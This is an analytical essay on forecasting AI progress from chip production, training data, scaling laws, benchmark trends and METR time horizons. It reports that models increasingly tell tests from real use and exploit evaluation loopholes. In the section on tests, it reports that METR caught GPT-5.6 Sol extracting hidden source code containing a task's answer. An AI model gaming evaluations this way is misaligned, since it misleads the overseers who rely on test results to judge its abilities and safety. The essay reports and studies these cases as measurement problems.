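# Chip production, data collection and real-world use as leading indicators of AI progress

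## What a leading indicator of AI progress would have to do

Forecasters of artificial intelligence (AI) usually plot the test scores of successive systems and extend the line. Another approach is to track what developers need to build the systems, chiefly computer chips and training data, and the jobs in which people already rely on AI. Forecasters who do this hope that these quantities change before AI's abilities do, and that they give some idea of which abilities will change. Economists have taken this approach to recessions since the 1930s, and much of the vocabulary comes from them.

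### Indicators and bottlenecks

A leading indicator is a measurable quantity that tends to change before the thing one wants to forecast. A coincident indicator changes at about the same time, and a lagging indicator changes afterwards. In a US economic recovery, for example, building permits tend to rise before most other production, because builders need them before they can start on new houses. The number of people on payrolls rises with the economy. The average time that unemployed people have been out of work falls only once the recovery has gathered strength. The Conference Board, an American business research group, classifies the three measures this way in its *Description of Components*. Its leading index combines ten series and anticipates turning points by around seven months, according to *LEI for the U.S. Fell Again in August*.

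A second borrowed idea, from chemistry, is the rate-limiting step, the slowest necessary step in a process, which sets the speed of the whole. For example, nitrogen dioxide reacts with carbon monoxide in two steps to give nitric oxide and carbon dioxide. First, two molecules of nitrogen dioxide react with each other, which is slow. The product then passes an oxygen atom to carbon monoxide, which is fast. Doubling the concentration of nitrogen dioxide makes the reaction run four times as fast, but doubling the carbon monoxide doesn't change the speed. Deliveries of carbon monoxide therefore wouldn't help anyone forecast the output of such a process, even though carbon monoxide is a necessary ingredient.

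IUPAC, the body that standardises chemical terms, formally defines the *rate-controlling step* of a reaction as the step whose rate constant affects the overall rate more strongly than any other. Some reactions have no single such step. AI progress may well resemble these reactions at times, with two or three inputs each holding it back a little.

### What goes into AI and what comes out

Developers train a model by adjusting its parameters, the numbers inside it, until it predicts examples well. This takes compute, data and algorithms. Training compute is the number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) the chips carry out, and data are the examples. Algorithms are the methods, and as these improve, reaching the same capability takes less compute.

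Measures of output include test scores and work done. The scores include summary measures such as the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests into one number, and time horizons, which measure ability by the length of task a system can finish. Capability means what a system can do at a stated level of reliability, and a score on one test is only evidence of it.

Douglas and Verstyuk (2025), in *Progress in Artificial Intelligence and its Determinants*, tried to connect the two sides over several decades. They used a standard formula from economics:

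Y = A × K^0.2 × L^0.8

Here Y is research output, K the stock of computing power, L the number of people in relevant jobs, and A a catch-all for productivity. The exponent 0.2 comes from the share of research organisations' output that is not spent on pay, so it was not tuned to fit AI. With a constant headcount, output doubles after five doublings of computing power. This roughly matches the long record, in which computing power has doubled about every two years and papers and patents about every ten.

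Measures built from tests grew faster, doubling every 2.5 to three years. One likely reason is that Douglas and Verstyuk assumed that AI takes a constant share of all computing, so a series for computing in general missed the growth in AI's share. Revenue at Nvidia, the main maker of AI chips, rose from the equivalent of 3% of American investment in computer equipment in 2010 to 18% in 2022.

### Five criteria

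*An Explicit Scoring System for Business Cycle Indicators* (Moore and Shiskin, 1967) reviewed 122 economic series to decide which deserved attention. It gave each up to 100 points on six criteria, including its role in the business cycle, the consistency of its timing and how promptly it was published. Moore and Shiskin conceded that the scores were partly arbitrary, but argued that an explicit scheme makes investigators state their judgment of each series so that others can check it. For AI, five criteria cover most of the same ground and add one or two new concerns.

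1. The indicator moves first, and its lead holds up in more than a couple of cases. Moore and Shiskin give a cautionary example. Unemployment among married men seemed to turn 15 months before the economy peaked, but that was the average of two observations, 19 months and 11. The longer record of total unemployment suggested about four. AI series are mostly short, so their leads deserve the same suspicion.

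2. It has a causal link to capability. Moore and Shiskin called the equivalent property the "sine qua non": however good its track record, a series with no key role in the process deserves little weight. A correlation without a mechanism can break at any time, and nobody will know why.

3. Outsiders can observe it, and soon enough to use it. For calling a recession, figures that arrived five or six months late were nearly worthless. Promptness has a price, though. In the marks that Zarnowitz (1992), in *Composite Indexes of Leading, Coincident, and Lagging Indicators*, reports, the American leading index got zero out of 100 for revisions, mainly because some of its components were never ready for the first release.

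4. It is specific to a domain. AI abilities are "jagged", as Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) put it in the *International AI Safety Report*: leading systems write code and answer expert-level science questions, yet struggle to count the objects in an image or to reason about physical space. A number that goes up for AI as a whole gives no hint as to which of these gaps will close.

5. It is hard to game. Even for ordinary economic statistics, Zarnowitz lists concealment and falsification among the possible sources of error. AI developers have an obvious interest in good test results, and the systems themselves add a complication, since Bengio and colleagues report that models now more often distinguish tests from real use and exploit loopholes in evaluations. A quantity is safer if a company can raise it only by paying for the real thing.

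Few series will do well on all five. Chip production is expensive to fake, but it doesn't show which domain will advance, because the same chip can train a chatbot or a robot. A test of laboratory skills is specific to its domain, but nobody can run it until the AI system being tested exists. Zarnowitz recommended combining indicators from different parts of the economy, because each works better under some conditions than others and occasionally gives false signals. In his view, a single failure counts against that indicator but not against the method, while a whole set of indicators failing together, even once, would be serious.

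### How an input can limit progress

The second criterion, the causal link, is the one that a formula can make precise. A scaling law is a fitted formula that relates a model's error to its size, its data or its training compute. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, trained more than 400 language models, from 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, on between 5 billion and 500 billion tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). They then fitted this:

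L = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

L is the loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts the next token. N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. E is the loss that even an ideal predictor would have, because text is not perfectly predictable. The term with N is the loss added by the model's finite size, and the term with D is the loss added by training on a finite amount of data. The published coefficients were E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. Training compute is about 6ND, or six operations per parameter per token.

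Hoffmann and colleagues also trained Chinchilla, which has 70 billion parameters, on 1.4 trillion tokens. The rule gives 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion, or about 5.9 × 10^23 FLOP. For the loss, 70 billion to the power 0.34 is about 4,900, so the size term is 406.4/4,900, or about 0.08. 1.4 trillion to the power 0.28 is about 2,500, so the data term is about 0.16. Adding E gives a loss of a little over 1.93.

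Now suppose the developer gets unlimited chips but no more text. As the model grows, the size term shrinks from 0.08 toward zero, but the data term stays at 0.16, so the loss levels off at about 1.85. The chip count would climb for years while the loss barely moved.

In the scaling law, holding one input fixed sets a floor on the loss, however much the other inputs grow. In Douglas and Verstyuk, by contrast, more computing power always increases output, even with a fixed number of researchers. Much of the disagreement over which indicators to watch is about which of these better describes a given domain, and for how long.

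The coefficients were fitted to past data, and the 0.16 no longer holds. In *Chinchilla Scaling*, Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024) recovered 240 of the original data points from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart and fitted the formula again. They got E = 1.8172, A = 482.01, B = 2085.43, α = 0.3478 and β = 0.3658. The first fit was wrong because the optimiser stopped too early, as the original researchers later confirmed, and rounding β to 0.28 increased the error. The published coefficients had already hinted at a problem, because they imply that a developer should use about 70 tokens per parameter, whereas Hoffmann and colleagues used 20 for Chinchilla, in line with their two other methods. The new coefficients also imply about 20.

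The table shows both penalties under both sets of coefficients for Chinchilla and for Gopher, an older model that used about the same compute.

| Model | Size term, published | Data term, published | Size term, re-estimated | Data term, re-estimated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher (280 billion parameters, 300 billion tokens) | 0.05 | 0.25 | 0.05 | 0.13 |
| Chinchilla (70 billion parameters, 1.4 trillion tokens) | 0.08 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.08 |

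On the re-estimated figures, Chinchilla had no single bottleneck. Gopher was limited mainly by data on both the original and re-estimated figures, with a data penalty at least twice its size penalty. Developers had been making models larger while still training them on about 300 billion tokens of text. Chinchilla, a quarter of Gopher's size, beat it on a wide range of tests, and this experimental result doesn't depend on either set of coefficients.

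The re-estimates weaken the worked case, but its logic still holds. Spending a hundredfold increase in compute entirely on a larger Chinchilla would lower the loss by about 0.065. Splitting the increase evenly between size and data would lower the loss by about 0.088, but would require ten times as much text. The even split is close to the best one because α and β are nearly equal. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) shows that this keeps the best ratio of tokens to parameters roughly constant as compute grows. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) made a separate fit on another collection of web text and put the best model for Gopher's compute budget at 70 billion parameters and 1.37 trillion tokens, which almost exactly matches Chinchilla.

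The formula describes the original runs well, but *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) found that its predictions get worse as the gap in compute widens between the models used to fit it and the model being predicted. For forecasting, this is a more serious problem than its coefficients, because a forecast has to predict across that gap. The fitting procedure is still widely used, and *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) notes that its grid of starting values is entirely heuristic.

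The 20-to-1 ratio of training tokens to parameters minimises loss only for a fixed training budget. Developers often go far past it on purpose because a small model with a lot of training is cheaper to run, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) points out. A jump in token counts may therefore reflect an effort to reduce the cost of serving customers. Loss is also an average over text, so it is only an indirect measure of capability at any particular job.

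### Data quantity, quality and coverage

D counts only tokens, which leaves out much of what people mean when they say that AI is short of data. *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the effects of advanced AI, distinguishes three data shortages.

Data quantity is how much data the developer has of the kinds already in its collection. Adding more encyclopaedia articles to those it already has would increase quantity. Data quality is how well the examples show a skill that is already in the collection. Replacing rough answers to hard mathematics problems with an expert's step-by-step solutions would improve quality. Data coverage is whether the skill appears at all. Instructions for operating the machines in a factory might be missing, for example. Gaps in coverage can also be less obvious, as when a collection holds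 thousands of finished financial models in Excel but no record of anyone building one.

The scaling law has a separate term only for the quantity of data. Quality affects the coefficients; Besiroglu and colleagues cite work in which better data lowered the optimal number of tokens per parameter. Coverage does not appear in the law, because loss measured on a body of text cannot reflect a skill that the text never covers. A developer could bring the data term close to zero and still have a model with no training data on how to operate a lathe.

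An input can limit AI progress in one domain but not another mainly because most data are specific to a domain, whereas a new cluster of chips can serve any project its owner chooses. Programmers have put enormous amounts of code online, and a computer can check automatically whether a program runs. Data are scarcer even for work closely related to programming. Forethought observes that there is abundant data on coding but much less that demonstrates good taste in choosing research questions. For many other jobs, barely any data exist. The same extra chips could therefore bring quick gains in coding and very little in factory work, and a forecaster who watched only chips could not predict the difference.

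Bottlenecks also change over time. According to Forethought, the scarcity of high-quality internet text was a reason to expect slower progress in 2025. The shortage probably had some effect, but the overall pace held because developers turned to reinforcement learning, in which a model improves by trial and error on tasks with an automatic grader. Limited data coverage might also stop being a bottleneck if enough people were willing to record their work. Forethought estimates that 1,000 people in one occupation, recording their screens and wearing head cameras, would produce about 300 years of experience in four months. Employers may not allow this, however, because for many firms those records are what keeps competitors out.

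## Extrapolating test scores

Extrapolating test scores doesn't require knowing which input is limiting AI progress. Chips, data and methods all affect what a finished model can do, so its score already reflects their combined effect. A score is also closer to what most people want to know, such as whether a model can fix their software, than the number of tokens used to train it.

Trends in scores have also been surprisingly regular. For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) timed people on programming tasks to measure the tasks' length, and gave the same tasks to AI models. Most of the researchers work at METR, a non-profit in Berkeley that tests AI systems. Between 2019 and early 2025, the length of task that the best models could complete with a 50% success rate doubled about every 207 days, from two seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for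 o3. Over those years, developers moved from models that continued a text to "reasoning" models, which work through a problem before answering. The same exponential trend fits both kinds fairly well, though o3 lies somewhat above it.

Steady exponential growth also limits how far a large measurement error can shift a forecast date. If METR's figures were ten times too high, models would make up the difference in a little over three doublings, or less than two years. Transformer's *Against the METR graph* reports that the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, called METR's suite "the best benchmark currently available for extrapolating to very capable AIs".

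### How scores become a trend

A single test makes a poor basis for a long trend because it only runs from 0% to 100%. The research group Epoch AI gets round this in its Capabilities Index (ECI) by fitting many tests together. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which gives each model a capability C and each benchmark a difficulty D:

score = σ(α × (C − D))

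Here σ is an S-shaped curve, σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^−x), which turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model whose capability equals the benchmark's difficulty scores 50%. Each benchmark has its own slope α, which is high when the questions are about equally hard. A small gain in capability then changes the score a lot.

Ho and colleagues fitted the formula to 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. Because the sets of benchmarks overlap, the fit can compare two models that were never tested on the same benchmark. To fix the scale, they gave WinoGrande, an easy test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The fit put GPT-4 at 1.60 and GPT-5 at 2.65. For these values, the formula predicts WinoGrande scores of 83% for GPT-4 and 93% for GPT-5, a small difference. On an imaginary test with a difficulty of 2.65 and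 a slope of 3, GPT-5 would score 50% and GPT-4 about 4%.

The capability of the best models rose by about 0.55 units a year. The formula has no term for dates or compute, so it doesn't force that rise to be linear. Epoch, which publishes the index on a different scale, puts the rise at 14 points a year since late 2024. OpenAI's in-house version has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian press report.

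METR doesn't infer difficulty from AI scores. It uses the time that people need. Kwa and colleagues had 170 tasks, which ranged from picking the right file out of four (three seconds) to software projects of up to 30 hours. Skilled professionals made more than 800 attempts, totalling 2,529 hours, and the geometric mean of the successful ones became the length of the task. For 21 tasks the researchers had to estimate it. Each model then tried each task about eight times, and they fitted another S-curve:

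P(success) = σ(β × (log h − log t))

Here t is the length of the task, and β sets how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer. The time horizon is h, because when t equals h the bracket is zero and the chance of success is 50%. Horizons at 80% success were about five times shorter, so o3's would be 22 minutes, compared with 110 minutes at 50%. Since the curve is symmetrical, o3 would complete about one in five tasks of nine hours, which is about five times as long as its 50% horizon.

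The horizon measures how hard a task is for people, not how long an AI can run unattended. It also doesn't imply that the AI has even odds of succeeding at every task of that length. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* gives the example of GPT-5, which has a horizon of about two hours and 17 minutes. Of the tasks between 90 minutes and three hours long, GPT-5 always succeeded at around a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

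### How tests wear out

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) describes how models typically max out a benchmark and a harder one replaces it. On MMLU, a test covering subjects from history to genetics, GPT-3 scored 43.9% in 2020 and GPT-4 reached 86.4% by 2023. Since 2024, the leading models have scored between 88% and 93%. About 6.5% of the questions contain errors, which leaves little room for legitimate improvement. Scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a harder successor, rose from 13.4% in early 2025 to 44.7% by April 2026.

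Models saturated FrontierMath Tier 4, Epoch's set of very hard mathematics problems, even faster. When it launched in July 2025, the best model solved about 5% of the problems. Fourteen months later, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6%, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch corrected the problem set between the two results, so they aren't strictly comparable, but the corrections can hardly explain most of the rise.

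In late 2025, Ho and colleagues ranked Tier 4 among the hardest tests but warned that they had probably overestimated the difficulty of the newest ones. Nearly all the scores on a new test sit on the flat bottom of the S-curve, where a model can improve a lot without solving many more problems. At 0.55 units a year, a benchmark would need a slope of about ten to go from 5% to 97.6% in 14 months. Either the problems were much closer together in difficulty than anyone could tell at the start, or mathematics advanced much faster than the general trend, and the two scores are compatible with both explanations.

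Some tests measure ability poorly because their questions are flawed. SWE-bench Verified is a set of programming problems from open-source projects, with automatic checks on the answers. In February 2026 OpenAI said that the benchmark no longer usefully measured coding ability, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that models often failed, and in at least 59.4% of them the checks rejected correct solutions. It also found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. The first fault lowers scores and the second raises them, so a forecaster can't tell whether the overall score is too high or too low.

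Ho and colleagues had already found that scores on SWE-bench Verified were worse than useless for predicting time horizons. Using models from 2024, Kwa and colleagues estimated that time horizons doubled about every 70 days on that benchmark and every 143 days on METR's own tasks. They suspected that the benchmark's annotators had underestimated how long the easier problems take people. Anyone extrapolating from that year could have got either rate, depending on the test. Other benchmarks may have similar faults. Epoch published a set of benchmark reviews in November 2026, and the newsletter *AI #196* (2026) notes that some common benchmarks have severe issues.

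METR's suite has a different problem, which is that it is running out of tasks that the most capable models fail. METR needs such tasks to find a model's horizon. Its estimate for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released in February 2026, was about 12 hours, with a 95% confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Joel Becker of METR told Lee that adding or removing a single task could have moved the estimate to something like 8 or 20 hours. METR now warns that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable. Longer tasks are expensive to add. At METR's minimum rate of $50 an hour, one person's attempt at a 160-hour task costs $8,000, and few good programmers can take a month off to attempt one.

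Cheating also makes test scores harder to extrapolate. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026 and caught it exploiting faults in the test environment more often than any other public model it had evaluated in the same set-up. On one task the model extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR's estimate of the model's time horizon depended almost entirely on how it counted such attempts.

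| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Failures (METR's standard rule) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discarded | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Successes | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR considered none of these robust. It judged that the model was not far beyond its rivals, based partly on other scores OpenAI had shared and partly on the long-term trend. That was a reasonable way to judge safety, but because METR used the trend in place of the measurement, a forecaster can't count the result as further support for the trend.

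### What a general trend leaves out

Ho and colleagues extended their trend by three years, to October 2028, and projected a gain three times the jump from GPT-4.5 to GPT-5. Even if the trend is real and continues, it's hard to say what such a system could do. They raise this difficulty too, and translate capability into time horizons partly to make it more concrete.

Time horizons are easier to picture but are measured mainly on tasks in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, though at different levels, and expects horizons on all economically valuable tasks to range over several orders of magnitude. Programming is also an unusually favourable case. METR chooses tasks that a computer can mark, and developers need automatic marking for reinforcement learning too, so the work that is easiest to test tends to be the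 easiest to train for. A trend based on that work probably makes AI look better at other tasks than it is. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR cautioned that Anthropic's own version of the ECI covers tasks that are easy to verify and may overstate the real improvement.

Agents' performance varies widely even within AI research. OpenAI's November 2026 update, *Research acceleration*, estimates that the company's agents succeed on their own at 79% of tasks that involve monitoring training runs, 35% of those that involve launching them, and 25% of those that involve writing code for the systems that serve models to users. A single horizon for AI research would average over these differences.

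The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), compares such internal figures with the benchmark trend. He calculates that, after an adjustment in the AI's favour, AI succeeds 80% of the time on OpenAI's real research tasks that are about 16 minutes long. Extrapolating from ECI scores gives a length 33 times as great. Part of the gap comes from which people are timed. When Kwa and colleagues tried tasks from METR's own codebase, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff who maintained it, and METR's horizons are closer to contractor time. If OpenAI's estimates assume experienced staff, adjusting for that difference would reduce Naam's factor of 33 to between two and seven. That is still a large gap, but it concerns task length at one point in time. His other claim, that the length of real tasks AI can complete has also grown more slowly than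 the trend implies, would be a bigger problem for extrapolation if it holds up. It rests on a few months of data, and OpenAI's staff may have given their agents harder work as the agents improved.

Test scores are also coincident indicators, so forecasters who extrapolate them have to assume that the trend will continue, and the scores can't be used to tell in advance when it will change. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives an example. In mid-January 2026, the longest time horizon on record was about five hours, and the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours by the end of the year. Cotra guessed 24 hours to allow for a possible acceleration. Within weeks, METR estimated Claude Opus 4.6's horizon at about 12 hours. The estimate was too noisy for her to take literally, but by early March she thought her forecast was much too conservative.

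Outsiders are also at a disadvantage because they see only released models. METR estimates that Anthropic's version of the ECI has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* The commentary *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) points out that someone looking only at public models could still argue that progress jumped once, with no lasting change of pace. RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the use of AI to build better AI.

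Time horizons can also mislead in a subtler way when they are used to measure the rate of progress. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 AIs without assuming that difficulty rises evenly with the logarithm of human time, and found that it hardly rises between 2 and 30 minutes. A model can therefore go from 3 minutes to 30 much more easily than from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold gains. If AIs improved steadily, their time horizons would seem to grow quickly through the first range and then slow down. The best models passed 30 minutes around the end of 2024, when o1 reached 40 minutes, and GPT-5 reached about three hours only eight months later. On Fithian's account, this later gain was more impressive than the earlier rise to 30 minutes.

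### Repairing the measures

Defenders of extrapolation can accept much of this and reply that testers keep improving their tests. When a benchmark becomes too easy for new models, Epoch can add harder ones to the index. The index also predicts better than a typical single benchmark. Ho and colleagues used it to predict the logarithm of METR's time horizons and got an R² of 0.85, where 1 would be a perfect fit, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks with enough data.

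The slope of METR's trend also seems more reliable than any single point on it. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people changed the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation, though the horizons could be off by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler couldn't test whether METR had used stronger programmers on the harder tasks, which might also affect the doubling time. Messy work, which lacks clear feedback, seems to lower the horizons more than it slows their growth. Among tasks of similar length, Kwa and colleagues found that models did worse on the messier ones but improved on them at a similar rate.

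These are good reasons to keep using the trend, but revising the tests can also change its slope. When METR (2026) moved to a larger task suite in January, its estimate of the time horizon's doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131. Its horizon estimates for two versions of GPT-4 fell by 35% and 57%, while its estimate for GPT-5 rose by 55%. Over two years, the horizon would grow by a factor of about 21 at the old rate and about 48 at the new one.

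METR revised its tests again in November 2026, when *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported on public models. METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Some abilities were still improving exponentially, but the models were weaker on tasks that call for judgment. For instance, when METR asked the models to design new AI evaluations, its staff considered none of them useful.

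Nobody could have predicted that result from the coding trend, and METR learned it only by writing the test. An index has much the same coverage problem as a training set. However Epoch combines benchmarks, a skill that none of them tests doesn't affect the index, and many jobs have no good test yet.

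## Watching chip production

Developers need chips before they can train a model, so chip production can be tracked before there is a finished model to test. Much of the hardware for the models of 2027 is already in data centres, in factories or on order. Only a few companies make it. TSMC, in Taiwan, fabricates nearly all leading AI chips. SK Hynix, Samsung and Micron make most of the high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacked chips that sit beside the processor and supply it with data. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet lithography machines, which print the finest circuits. Epoch AI's *What you need to know about AI chips* explains that output grows only as fast as the slowest part of this supply chain.

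None of these companies can expand quickly, so their capacity limits how much computing power all AI developers together can add over the next year or two, whatever the developers announce. This limit is informative because most AI chips are new. Epoch AI estimates that the world's stock of AI computing power tripled in 2025, so chips delivered that year made up two-thirds of the stock by year-end. Chips also matter for years after they are made. For Nvidia's leading designs since the V100, the median gap between a chip's release and the last frontier model trained on it was 3.9 years.

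Chip production is also hard to fake because it shows up in several companies' accounts, so outsiders can check one estimate against another. In April 2025, for example, American export rules stopped Nvidia from selling its H20 chip in China, and Nvidia wrote off $1.9 billion of inventory. Epoch AI's *Methodology*, which explains its estimates of chip components, divides that sum by the estimated cost of making an H20 to get 600,000 to 700,000 chips, in line with independent reports.

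### From wafer to working data centre

Google's TPU v7 is a typical recent AI chip. TSMC prints the chip's circuits on 12-inch silicon discs, called wafers, using its 3-nanometre process, N3. Each wafer yields dozens of usable dies, the small rectangles that do the computing. TSMC publishes its revenue from each process every quarter, and in the last quarter of 2025 its 3-nanometre wafers brought in $8.01 billion. At about $20,000 a wafer, that is roughly 400,000 wafers. SemiAnalysis, a chip research firm, put the number at 385,000.

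This figure gives very little warning. Epoch AI assumes that TSMC finishes a wafer about ten weeks before the designer sells the chip, though elsewhere Epoch AI puts fabrication at 16 weeks before shipment. TSMC reports its revenue only after the quarter ends. If the gap is ten weeks, a chip from a wafer finished in early January would be sold by mid-March, before outsiders had seen the revenue. That revenue also includes wafers for phones and PCs.

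Memory companies make the HBM, while TSMC makes the dies. Micron and SK Hynix disclose some of their HBM revenue, and Epoch AI divides each company's revenue by its estimated market share to estimate the size of the whole market. Epoch AI is more confident in the annual totals, about $18 billion in 2024 and $35 billion in 2025, than in any single quarter. These are dollar figures, so a price rise can look like growth in output.

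Advanced packaging joins the dies and the memory about eight weeks before the sale. TSMC's version, CoWoS, places them side by side on an interposer, a thin layer of silicon with very dense wiring. TSMC doesn't publish its packaging capacity, but industry analysts estimate it at 13,000 to 16,000 wafers a month at the end of 2023 and 65,000 to 75,000 at the end of 2025.

*How AI Chips Are Made*, by the AI policy think tank IAPS, describes how the finished package then goes into a device, the device into a server, and the server into a data-centre rack. Server assembly is harder to follow, and Epoch AI's component estimates leave out servers, networking and cooling. Unsold stock is one visible sign. In January 2026 Nvidia held $21.4 billion of inventory, including $8.8 billion of unfinished goods and $8.8 billion of finished ones. Epoch assumes that Nvidia sells most of its finished and nearly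 finished chips within about a quarter, but some take longer. According to Reuters, Nvidia had some 700,000 H200 chips in stock at the end of 2025, which it probably meant to sell in China once it had export approval.

Data centres give much earlier warning, because their owners need permits before they build and satellites can photograph the construction. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* tracks 86 sites this way, which have an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power. A one-gigawatt site takes about 2.1 years to build, according to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, so one that breaks ground in late 2026 should open around the end of 2028.

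Forecasters can use these plans to project how large the biggest data centre will be. The largest known today, Colossus 2 in Memphis, has the computing power of about 1.5 million Nvidia H100 chips. Meta's Hyperion should reach the equivalent of 3.7 million by January 2028. If no other site reaches that size first, the record will have been doubling about every 11 months, slower than the seven months Epoch AI found for the period since August 2024.

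The last step is the power connection. A data centre draws roughly twice as much electricity as its chips alone, because of cooling and other equipment. Large American power plants have historically taken two to six years to build, so permits for them are another early signal. If the power is late, the chips sit in warehouses but still appear in the sales figures, because Epoch AI's *AI Chip Sales* counts chips on delivery.

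### Lead times for new capacity

A chip can pass through existing factories in a few months, but expanding those factories takes years. Edelman and Ho of Epoch AI estimated how long a company would take to go from planning a new AI model to deploying it, at different levels of investment in compute.

| What has to happen | Company's investment in compute | Lead time |
|---|---|---|
| Rent chips | Under $30 million | About zero |
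| Buy chips | $30 million to $1 billion | About half a year |
| Build a data centre | $3 billion | 1 to 2 years |
| Build a very large data centre or a power plant | $10 billion to $30 billion | 2 to 3 years |
| Substantially upgrade a chip factory (fab) | $30 billion | 2 years |
| Build a new leading-edge fab | $300 billion | 4 to 5 years |

The upgrade takes about two years because ASML needs 12 to 18 months to deliver its machines, and TSMC then has to install them and get them working well. Building a new fab takes around three years, and permits and other preparation can add more. From the top row to the bottom row, investment grows 10,000-fold and the lead time grows by four to five years, so Edelman and Ho estimate that each tenfold increase in compute adds about a year. This estimate is rough, and they put it at eight months in a closing caveat.

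Edelman and Ho expected longer lead times to slow the growth of computing power. Investors don't know what returns to expect, so they would rather spend in stages and see how each one pays off before starting the next. As the stages take longer, so do the waits between them. When Edelman and Ho wrote, OpenAI had over $15 billion worth of compute, growing 2.2-fold a year. At that rate it would have a trillion dollars' worth around 2030, but they thought lead times would push this back to about 2035. A single delay of one year per tenfold increase would add less than two years, and the rest comes from the waits accumulating.

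Spending on compute hasn't slowed yet. Epoch AI's *Our latest work* reports in November 2026 that it is growing threefold a year at OpenAI and fourfold at Anthropic. Investors seem more willing to commit early than Edelman and Ho assumed. Builders can also beat the usual lead times, as xAI did when it finished the first Colossus data center, with over 100,000 H100s, in 122 days. But nobody has built a leading-edge fab that quickly, and Anthropic's spending, close to $40 billion a year, has only recently reached the level at which Edelman and Ho expected fabs to become the constraint.

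Slow expansion makes chip supply easier to forecast. If TSMC decides on a new leading-edge fab in early 2027, the fab will probably start full production in 2031 or later. The AI build-out began in late 2022, but TSMC's capital spending didn't pass its previous peak until 2025, according to SemiAnalysis, as reported in The Decoder's *AI chips are pushing everything else off TSMC's most advanced production lines*. Because an upgrade takes two years, anyone who was confident in 2024 that demand would keep growing could have predicted the 2026 wafer shortage, though it was hard to be confident about demand.

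### How fast capacity is growing

Counting chips would be misleading because some are far more powerful than others. Epoch AI estimates that in the last quarter of 2023, Google took delivery of about 388,000 TPU v5e chips and Nvidia sold about 422,000 H100s and H200s, but the TPUs had less than a fifth of the Nvidia chips' computing power. Epoch therefore converts each chip to H100-equivalents by dividing its peak number of 8-bit operations per second by the H100's. A TPU v7 counts as about 2.3 H100s.

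Measured this way, the capacity sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024, doubling every nine months. In 2023 it grew about sixfold, as companies rushed to buy the new H100 after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. Growth may have slowed further since 2024. Epoch AI notes that the evidence is not statistically significant and that the apparent slowdown could reflect a lull between chip generations, because Nvidia had booked no sales of its new Rubin chips by the end of July 2026.

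Part of the growth comes from better chips. According to Epoch AI, performance per dollar spent on AI chips has risen about 49% a year since 2023. Dividing the overall growth factor of 2.5 by 1.49 gives about 1.7, which is roughly how fast spending on chips has grown each year after inflation. Performance per dollar barely improved until mid-2024, then roughly doubled as Nvidia's Blackwell chips took over, so a forecaster who tracked only spending would have missed the jump.

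The series covers only new chips. The total stock grew faster, by about 3.3-fold a year from 2022 in Epoch AI's earlier series, because sales before 2023 were so small that each year's new chips far exceeded the existing stock. If sales keep growing 2.5-fold a year, the stock's growth will settle at the same rate.

Most of these estimates have a 90% confidence interval that extends by a factor of about 1.5 in either direction. As with METR's time horizons, fast growth limits how much such errors affect forecast dates. With growth of 2.5-fold a year, a constant error of that size would shift a forecast date by just over five months.

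### The scarcest step in late 2026

Packaging was the main bottleneck in late 2024 and early 2025. Epoch AI estimates that the four largest American designers of AI chips (Nvidia, Google, Amazon and AMD) used 98% of TSMC's CoWoS packaging capacity in the last quarter of 2024 and 99% in the first quarter of 2025. TSMC then expanded capacity from about 39,000 to about 66,000 wafers a month over the year, and by the end of 2025 the four designers were using 84% of it.

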